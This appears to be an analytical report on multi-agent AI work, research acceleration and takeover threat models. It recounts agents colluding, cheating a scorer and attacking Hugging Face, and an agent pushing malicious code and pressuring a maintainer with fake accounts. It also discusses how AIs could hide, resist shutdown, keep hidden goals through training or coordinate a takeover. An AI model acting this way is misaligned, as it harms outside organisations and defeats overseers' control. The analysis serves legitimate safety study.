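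Neither completion time shows how well the work divided. Suppose 50 agents worked on the Fermat proof for the 11 days it took. One agent would have needed 550 days if the job divided perfectly, but only about 115 days if λ was 0.6.

These projects also started from proofs that people had already found. The agents knew roughly what each lemma should be, whereas the Navier–Stokes agents did not know which lemmas they would need, or even whether to try to prove or disprove the claim. So the two projects are good evidence that dozens of agents can speed up work with a known plan, but weak evidence about whether they can find new proofs.

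### The Hugging Face incident

In all three mathematical projects, people chose the goal and brought the agents together. In July 2026, a large group of agents formed without anyone's permission. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that other agents were running at the same time and found a way to exchange messages.

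*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

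OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model roughly the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

The group organized itself quickly. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Agents that received an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that started with the coordinator. The agents also developed shared signals for claiming, pausing or vetoing a job.

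Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own test, because the results would help the others. Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "rational sacrifice" and thought the agents' focus on collective effort was one of the report's most striking findings, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

The agents in the incident found each other and agreed on a plan within days, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. This weakens the argument that many copies may be no more dangerous than one because they might fail to coordinate. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, Ayham Boucher of Cornell University points out that the agents could settle on a plan faster than human attackers could assemble a group of cybersecurity experts.

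The incident does not show that copies will cooperate regardless of their goals. The agents with impossible tasks all had the same problem, and a general way to fool the scorer would have solved it for all of them. In Anthropic's simulation, three copies rewriting one program had incompatible jobs and fought each other. Shared interests may explain most of the difference, though they don't easily explain why some agents risked their own scores.

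Nobody had told the agents to cooperate during the test, but OpenAI had trained them in teamwork, which may have taught them to look for partners. Researchers could compare them with similar models that lacked this training by giving those models the same impossible tasks. They could also give the original agents tasks they could complete, so that the agents had less to gain from each other's help.

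The 1,200 agents were a small share of those OpenAI launched, at most about 6 percent if there were 20,000 or more. Many agents may never have found the message board, so this share doesn't measure how many were willing to join. The vast majority of those using the board on the afternoon of July 11 took part in the attack.

The agents also shared a large mistake. They had soon found a way to produce the answers the scorer required, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put it in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack. The warning about the check passed from agent to agent, and a group with more varied members might have questioned it sooner.

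Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. They based this on reading the records, and nobody tested a single agent with the same amount of time and computation as the group. They had to rely on AI to read most of the records, and the AI was unreliable. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk said it was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period around the attack, so it did not cover the earlier incidents in training.

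collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes another apparent case of unapproved cooperation, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made about 18,000 posts on a public website and shared answers during a research task.

### Tasks in AI research

The most important use of large groups of agents may be AI research, and OpenAI's agents are getting better at it. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks they complete unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

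Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some of the improvement may come from a change in the tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the models stayed the same. If they gave better models harder jobs, the figures would understate the improvement. Testing the March and October models on the same set of tasks would show how much the models improved.

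The source of the ideas is also changing, but slowly. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas.

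Arvind Narayanan objects that automating tasks is not the same as making faster progress. Even instant coding would speed up a project by only a limited amount, as Amdahl's law implies, because researchers would still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments. Researchers might then start more projects, but they would need more chips to run them.

OpenAI accepted much of this in its September report. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and it does not expect overall progress to keep pace with agent use. Chips already seem to be scarce. In August, new security rules reduced the chips assigned to training work on Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week. Researchers working with other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, which means they had more experiments waiting than chips to run them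 on.

### More tokens than experiments

The gap between activity and results is widest in Naam's comparison, where tokens per researcher rose 124-fold and experiments rose 1.6-fold. The 124-fold rise is measured from December 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The typical researcher hardly used agents then, so even moderate use by August would look like an enormous increase.

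A fairer measure of the input counts people as well as agents. In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 workdays for each day of human work. If agents had done almost nothing in December and an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labor would have risen about fourfold. The 1.6-fold rise in experiments would then imply an exponent of about 0.33, well above the 0.1 that the token count implies. If an agent's day were worth only a fifth of a person's, total labor would have risen 1.6-fold, the same as the number of experiments.

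The same data therefore fit both severe crowding and no crowding. Because OpenAI's supply of chips also grew during the period, a fair comparison would need teams with the same supply of chips but different numbers of agents.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's members. If six people with agents are as useful as ten without them, agents add about two-thirds to a team's output. Agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October, so each agent-day would be worth roughly a tenth of a researcher's day. The staff were guessing about a hypothetical trade, but they use the agents every day.

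### Measured progress

The best answer to Narayanan's objection would be evidence that the models themselves are improving faster, regardless of how many tasks agents complete. OpenAI has modest evidence of this. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test scores into one number. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate is about 17 percent higher. But the two periods overlap, and OpenAI's average includes many months before agents did much of the work, so a recent acceleration would barely show.

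METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found a much larger change, with an overall estimate that progress has roughly doubled. That estimate draws partly on Anthropic's version of the same index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This figure includes models that Anthropic has not released. An earlier estimate, without the newest of them, was 1.7.

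METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80 percent of it, as METR estimates, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Most of that help came from agents assisting people rather than working on their own.

This is stronger evidence than a count of completed tasks because it measures the models that the research produced, but it does not fully answer Narayanan. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster.

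Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and the answers from OpenAI's staff support that view. A team whose members were 12 times as productive with agents should be willing to lose more than 90 percent of its people to keep the agents, but OpenAI's researchers said they would give up only 40 percent. The differences between the companies' models and questions are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

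Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, overall progress could have only doubled, as it would if staff did 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed. Whether the remaining 45 percent stays slow matters more for the future than whether the present speedup is 1.3 or 3. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

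Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to know exactly how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody can observe how the same company would have done over the same year without AI. Anthropic or OpenAI could get a better estimate by taking agents away from randomly selected research teams for three months and comparing their results with the other teams', though few teams would agree to take part.

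## Whether a human-level population could overpower humanity

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if a far larger population of AIs, each about as capable as a skilled person, tried to defeat humanity.

### Karnofsky's argument

By "defeat", Karnofsky means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not just mislead people. His argument on Cold Takes has five premises:

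1. AIs will have the skills of capable people at any work that someone can do remotely from a computer.
2. There will be enough AIs to rival the human population.
3. The AIs will be able to increase their resources by earning money, renting more chips and finding ways to run more copies on each chip.
4. The AIs will share aims that are opposed to human control.
5. The AIs will coordinate with one another to achieve those aims.

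Karnofsky concludes that if all five are true, the AIs could defeat the combined forces of the world. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about such a population even if none of its members were geniuses.

Karnofsky assumes the last two premises without arguing for them. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" developers keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves why AIs would do this to later essays. So he concludes only that AIs could win if they tried. He finds this alarming in itself, because very few things could end civilization even if they tried. He thinks people should be asking why such AIs wouldn't be dangerous.

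The ability to take over is not enough to make something a threat. Most armies could overthrow their governments if every soldier wanted to, but governments keep armies anyway. Governments have centuries of experience with what makes soldiers loyal, though, and nobody has comparable experience with human-level AI.

The premise about numbers is also uncertain. Estimates of how many copies a developer could run at first range from a few thousand to several hundred million, and at the low end people would outnumber the AIs by more than a million to one. Karnofsky expects people to close much of this gap themselves by running more AIs, because doing so is profitable. He also expects them to give AIs a part in running companies, and perhaps robots and weapons. He doesn't think keeping the number of AIs small would be safe, because an escaped AI could then multiply on rented chips with little competition.

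### Bodies and off switches

Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could still recruit people to act for them, operate machines remotely and make money through research and trading. Presidents and generals also get nearly everything done through other people, so the lack of a body is not decisive. But AIs that rely on people face the same difficulty as any human conspirator. A contributor to the online discussion *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that human power comes almost entirely from other humans, who can refuse to help, ask for more money or go to the police.

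The post that began the discussion adds that an AI no more capable than a person would not survive for long if it killed everyone, because it would have to keep the power on and replace broken hard drives itself. AIs that wanted people dead would therefore first need enough robots to run an economy. AIs that wanted only control could keep people at work, so taking over would be easier than causing extinction.

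People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to protect itself somehow, probably with human help or by hiding what it was doing. Even if people noticed, they might not know how serious the threat was. Shutting down every suspect AI would also deprive people of servers and robots they needed to defend themselves.

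*How dangerous is human-level AI?* notes that deleting an AI that exists in one place is easier than killing a person. Deleting it becomes much harder once it has copied itself. Copying the file takes minutes, but running the copies takes specialized chips, most of which belong to a few companies. If each H100 chip could run ten copies, as Karnofsky's figures imply, a million copies would need 100,000 chips, which use about as much electricity as 60,000 American homes. That many copies would be hard to hide unless they ran on a company's chips and the company thought they were working for it.

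### Rival AIs and AI helpers

Many companies and governments will have advanced AI, so perhaps no single group of AIs could overpower the rest. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new technology. He doesn't think this answer helps if AIs everywhere have different goals from people and are willing to join forces, because then only the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans matters. His conclusion follows, but only if both assumptions hold. If AIs from different developers have different goals, each has a reason to stop the others from taking over.

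Some people in online debates argue that an AI's chance of taking over depends on how capable it is compared with its rivals, human or AI. A human-level AI might be very dangerous if it were the only one, but much less so if a thousand equally capable AIs were working for people. On this view, the danger comes from one group getting far ahead, and a general rise in ability is no great threat. Copying makes such a lead easier to get, because a developer with most of the world's chips could run more copies than all its rivals combined, even if every model were equally intelligent.

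The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, make the most detailed case that people would have AI on their side. They distinguish AIs with short-term goals from AIs with long-term goals. A short-term goal is a job that someone can judge when it is finished, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. A long-term goal, such as running a country well, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. Barak and Edelman accept that AIs with long-term goals may exist, but they argue that such an AI would have to defeat people who were using short-term AIs, not people without any AI.

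Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AIs. They expect the second firm to have little advantage. AI might be far better than people at engineering, but they argue that extra intelligence is worth less in a leader, because the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate long-term plans to work. They cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations, where chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

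The scores show that companies do not choose leaders mainly for their intelligence. Ambition, contacts and luck also affect who gets the job, so more intelligent leaders might still do better.

Barak and Edelman were answering people who fear AI far more intelligent than humans. Limiting AIs to human-level intelligence strengthens Barak and Edelman's argument, because such AIs would have no special talent for strategy. But the outcome would then depend on which side had more engineers, programmers and researchers. Most of those would be AIs, so people would be safe only if the AIs working for them stayed loyal.

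Barak and Edelman think they would, because developers can train powerful AIs entirely on short-term jobs. A takeover would require all these systems to develop roughly the same long-term goal, and they see no reason to expect this unless the goal helped with the jobs. A reply under *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes another way such goals could persist. If an AI already has a long-term goal during training and does badly at its jobs, training will change it, and it may lose the goal. It therefore has a reason to do well whatever the goal is, and its developers would see only good work.

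This reply explains how a hostile aim could survive training, but not where it would come from. It also implies that AIs from different developers could keep very different aims, which counts against the premise that they would all share the same aim.

One part of Barak and Edelman's 2022 case is out of date. When they wrote, reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had had little success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it to train agents for jobs that take hours, and sometimes reward whole teams of agents for reaching a goal together. Such jobs are still much shorter than a plan to take over the world, but longer than predicting the next word.

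Some evidence suggests that AI helps defenders. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. An essay in Persuasion argues that an AI able to design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine. But a virus can spread without the trials, factories and clinics that a vaccine needs.

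Software fixes are faster to distribute, but people still have to install them. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the 2026 annual review of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that had a fix available. AI helpers could find every flaw in a hospital's computers, but the hospital would still be open to attack if nobody there had time to fix them.

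### Whether copies would act together

Copies of one model don't necessarily have the same aims. If each copy wants to finish its own job, copies with conflicting jobs are rivals. If they instead all want a particular change in the world, such as the repeal of a law, they share a goal, and any of them could accept being switched off to achieve it. In experiments with present models, copies fought when their jobs conflicted, while hundreds of agents cooperated in the Hugging Face incident, where one trick would have solved all their problems.

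Copies with a common aim would have a great advantage over people. A contributor to *How dangerous is human-level AI?* notes that a human army has to prevent soldiers from stealing supplies, changing sides or overthrowing their commander. A company has to keep staff from leaving for higher pay. An organization of completely loyal copies would have none of these problems, so it might outperform a human organization of the same size even if no copy was more capable than a person.

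Karnofsky says little about how AIs would coordinate, except that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Trusting those messages would be harder than sending them. An AI invited to join a revolt would have to decide whether the invitation came from another copy or from a developer testing its loyalty. Developers can also give copies different instructions, or retrain some of them, without telling the rest. Human conspirators face the same danger from informers, but developers can also restart an AI from a saved state and try a different approach.

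### Early failures as warnings

If some AIs tried to take over and failed, people might have time to prevent the next attempt. Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people who have mostly stayed quiet start fighting soon after they see a chance to win. AIs waiting for such a chance would behave well while their numbers grew.

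However, some AIs might have a reason to act too soon. If an AI expected its developer to replace it within months with a more capable model that had different aims, waiting would be pointless. It might try to take over even though it would probably fail, and the attempt would alert people to the danger.

A contributor to *How dangerous is human-level AI?* imagines that anyone trying to take over the world must overcome a thousand obstacles, each with a 1 percent chance of stopping the attempt. An attempt would then succeed about once in 23,000 tries, and if 100,000 AIs made independent attempts, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one succeeded. But if people learned from the first few failures and raised each obstacle's chance of stopping an attempt to 2 percent, the success rate would fall to about one in 600 million. The chance that at least one of 100,000 attempts succeeded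 would then be about one in 6,000. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that modest improvements to many defenses can outweigh a large number of attackers.

People would have to make those improvements, and a commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that they mostly won't. The commenter expects each failure to persuade a few people and leave the rest unmoved, as has happened with climate change.

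The response to the incidents of 2026, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems, partly supports this prediction. In August the NCSC warned that detecting such incidents afterward would not be enough. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The warnings got the government's attention within months but did not produce binding rules in that time.

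### A debate about the name

The online forum post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* considers a world in which AI stays near human level for a long time. It compares AI to a colony of "ems", software emulations of a human brain, that all have the same values, can run very fast and can test drugs and surgery on copies of themselves. The post's guess is that a comparable AI could kill everyone before anyone built a much smarter one, if it gained control of its servers and had enough chips.

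One respondent thinks that even a single AI might overpower humanity if it had the abilities of an ambitious, charismatic and methodical person and very inhuman motives. Hardly anyone with such abilities has ever patiently tried to wipe out humanity, so it is not reassuring that nobody has done it. Another contributor answers that plenty of capable people have tried to wipe out some part of humanity, and few of them succeeded. This is some evidence that the larger task would be very hard for one AI, but it is weaker evidence about a colony of AIs.

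A third participant objects that the colony is not human-level AI, because a mind equal to all of humanity put together, with perfect coordination, is "literally a superintelligence". This participant also suggests that for decades computers might run a human-level mind at only a fiftieth of human speed. That now looks unlikely, because current AI agents already do many tasks faster than people, though they might remain expensive.

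*The IABIED statement is not literally true* accepts that such a collective would be a superintelligence, but argues that it might be harmless. Its scenario has billions of copies, each about as intelligent as the author's cleverer friends and running 100 times as fast as a person. They would soon surpass humanity in science, business and war, which meets the definition of superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But if each copy were also as decent as those friends, the collective would probably not kill everyone. The author suggests switching off each copy after 20 years of its own time (73 days of ours), so that none could drift far from its original values, and having copies less than a year old watch the older ones.

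Critics replied that a civilization of AIs could go wrong in ways that a single AI would not, and that it might build something more powerful and dangerous, as people seem to be doing now. The author agreed that relying on the plan would be "deeply irresponsible" and claimed only that its chance of working was better than 10 percent.

Calling the collective a superintelligence doesn't change how dangerous it is. But the exchange shows that a population's size and speed are a poor guide to the danger, because the same billion copies could be an invading army or an extremely productive workforce, depending on what they wanted.

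### Small armies and large populations

Karnofsky's argument relies on AIs coming to rival people in number, but small armies have sometimes conquered large empires. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, and took the Aztec capital two years later, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro and a few hundred Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while his army of about 40,000 was nearby. The Spaniards executed him in 1533 and took Cuzco the same year, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*.

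Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI, adds a Portuguese example in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with only modest advantages in technology and strategy. If so, an AI would not need godlike powers to take over.

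Historians credit the Spanish victories to boldness, guns and horses, and to divisions within the empires that brought the invaders local allies. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the smallpox that swept through the Aztec capital in 1521 as much credit for the city's fall as Spanish arms and strategy. Albuquerque had no help from disease, but he was taking ports, not whole empires.

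These conquests are good evidence that numbers alone do not decide a conflict, and that a small force can win by getting its enemies to fight each other. They cannot show how likely this is, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded better than those that failed. The comparison with AI is also loose, because the Aztecs had never met Spaniards, whereas people build AI, study it and own the computers it runs on.

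Large populations have often failed to overthrow small elites. The nobility won the German Peasants' War of 1524–25 against far more numerous peasants, and as many as 100,000 people died. In Jamaica, enslaved people outnumbered white colonists by about ten to one, yet the colonial government crushed major revolts in 1760 and 1831. The rebels had strong reasons to share an aim, but their rulers had most of the weapons, could call in troops from elsewhere and punished anyone they suspected of plotting.

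In the French colony of Saint-Domingue the ratio was similar, but the revolt of 1791 succeeded and led to the founding of Haiti. The French Revolution had divided the colony's rulers, and yellow fever later destroyed much of the army France sent to retake it. In Haiti, Mexico and Peru, the winners faced divided opponents, and disease also helped them in Haiti and Mexico.

Karnofsky's second premise, that AIs will rival people in number, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. A smaller AI population might win with human allies, and a larger one might lose if people stayed united and controlled its communications. The failed revolts are a poor guide in one respect, because an AI population could double within weeks, which no population ruled by an elite has been able to do.

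### Misuse by people

A catastrophe does not require a takeover. People who use AI to do harm supply the hostile aim themselves and can organize the AI copies. So misuse requires only the first of Karnofsky's premises, that AIs have the skills of capable people, and it can begin as soon as AI has enough skill in one dangerous field.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results that show how close present models are to this in computer security. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research, and did not plant any route in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on its first attempt, in just over five hours. It succeeded in all 12 of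 its runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Nobody helped the models during the runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but it may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would get the same result about 5 percent of the time. Progress has still been very fast. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier and much weaker test network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

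The conditions favored the attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had automated protection, but some of its defenses were off or out of date, and no person or AI was watching it and responding. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though no passwords. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services.

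Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a good security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

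Tests on real products give similar results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model completed any challenge in the highest category.

The low price may matter as much as the success rate. At the median cost, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra, far more than any team of human specialists could make for the same money. A criminal group would still have to get around the developer's safeguards and then profit from the systems it broke into. The safeguards will matter less once comparable models have open weights, which anyone can download and run without supervision. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four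 to seven months earlier. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports a forecast that open-weight models may match the Astra models' abilities in 2027.

Real attacks have so far been less dramatic than the tests. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year covered by its 2026 review, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The NCSC observed AI being used in real attacks, but none of these uses made a new class of attack possible. It expects AI-powered malware to be used in a ransomware attack on essential British services by 2028.

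Even familiar kinds of cyberattack can do enormous damage if there are enough of them. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion). Forty attacks on that scale would cost $100 billion, which meets the financial threshold for a catastrophe used in a 2025 survey of AI risks. Far more would have to go wrong for cyberattacks to kill a million people.

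### Reckless agents

An agent can also cause unintended harm by pursuing its task without enough care. In July 2026, during a routine AISI security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

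This behavior doesn't require hostile aims or a common plan. It becomes more dangerous as the number of agents grows, even if each agent stays equally careful. Suppose one agent in 10 million causes a serious accident on any given day. A company running a thousand agents would expect an accident every 27 years, while one running a million would expect one every ten days. Most accidents would be small compared with a catastrophe, but copies of a model share its faults, so many could make the same mistake at once.

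### Gradual loss of influence

People might also lose control without any attack. Rulers have always needed other people to grow food, pay taxes and fight wars, and this has given ordinary people some power over them. If AI could do most of this work, rulers would need people much less. A contributor to *How dangerous is human-level AI?* argues that this could let one person dominate the world permanently, even if the AI obeyed its owner perfectly and was not much more capable than a human.

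Human-level ability would be enough for this, because an employer will replace a worker with a machine that is equally good and cheaper. The change could also happen without a dictator. Companies and ministries could each hand over decisions to AI because their rivals had done so, until no person understood enough to take the decisions back. Barak and Edelman think company boards would be reluctant to trust an AI chief executive blindly, but even a board that never appointed one would give up much of its control if it approved whatever its AI advisers recommended.

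Laws and voting rights can protect people whose labor nobody needs, at least while other people enforce them. Retired people in rich democracies have great political influence although they no longer work, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. But many governments funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers, are autocratic. Nobody has tested whether laws and voting rights would still protect people if AIs also staffed the police, the army and the courts.

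### The premise that matters most

Karnofsky's argument depends most on the premise that AIs would share aims opposed to human control. AIs are already acquiring the skills he describes, and skilled AIs could probably earn money and gain resources. The Spanish conquests suggest they might not need to match people in number. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents with a common interest can organize themselves within days. But if AIs did not share a hostile aim, many of the most capable ones would help prevent a takeover, and Barak and Edelman would probably be right about who would win.

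It is also the premise with the least evidence. The agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 were trying to complete a task or cheat on a test, not to overthrow anyone. These break-ins show that developers can't yet reliably control what their agents do, but not that AIs from different companies would come to want the same thing.

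## Physical and institutional limits on fast AI

Most plans, harmful or not, eventually have to wait for something other than thought, such as a delivery, a laboratory result or a court ruling. Skeptics argue that thinking is rarely the bottleneck, so adding more and faster thinkers would change less than one might expect. This argument would apply even if intelligence had no upper limit. If it is right, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over a large population of human-level copies, because both would spend much of their time waiting for the same things.

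### What can run short

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of this argument, although he expects AI to change the world quickly. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, and lists five things that can limit what more of it achieves.

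| Limit | Amodei's example | How better thinking might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time, and many have to follow one another | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
| Missing data | Physicists have many theories of particles but too few measurements to choose between them | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
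| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Hardly at all |
| Human rules and habits | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits | Improve the trial system, or make trials smaller |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

A simple formula shows how strong such limits can be. Let P stand for physical resources, such as laboratories and factories, and I for the supply of thinking, with both equal to 1 today. Suppose that

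output = 2 ÷ (1/P + 1/I)

Ten times as much thinking then raises output by 82 percent, and an unlimited amount only doubles it. But the formula assumes that thinking is a poor substitute for physical resources. It also holds P fixed, whereas AIs could help build more laboratories.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy would be somewhat more capable than the most able people, but much of the forecast depends on the number of copies and their speed, so a good part of it would still hold if AI could not pass human level. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses the same definition for the level of AI that he thinks raises concerns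 for civilization.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei argues that powerful AI would not transform the world within days, because it would have to build hardware and run experiments. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. In biology, his own field before AI, he expects it to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

The estimate rests on Amodei's view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. One such discovery is CRISPR, a method for editing genes that comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. The same few people also tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. If so, a much larger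 number of skilled researchers could make such discoveries perhaps ten times as often.

Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many bacterial oddities, and nobody could tell which would be useful. Scientists with one famous discovery also find it easier to get money and good students for the next. Still, slow experiments alone are unlikely to explain a 25-year gap, and millions of copies of an AI could investigate far more of the oddities than biologists had time to.

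### A ten-year project

Suppose a new kind of battery takes ten years to develop, four of thinking and six of experiments and construction. AI that thinks ten times as fast as people would cut the four years to about five months, so the project would take 6.4 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the six years of experiments and construction, so the project could go at most 1.67 times as fast, as Amdahl's law implies.

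Better thinking can also shorten the six years. Suppose they consist of eight six-month experiments, run one after another, followed by two years of building a factory. If the team learned enough from each result to need only three experiments, the project would take 3.5 years, assuming that thinking takes no time. With more laboratories, the team could run all eight experiments at once and finish in 2.5 years, but it couldn't use the result of one to design the next.

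AI limited to human-level intelligence could achieve some of this by giving every project an experimenter as good as the best human one, with the equivalent of years to think about each result. How much this would help depends on the field. Engineers can simulate a bridge well enough to build it without testing full-size versions, but nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to replace a drug trial.

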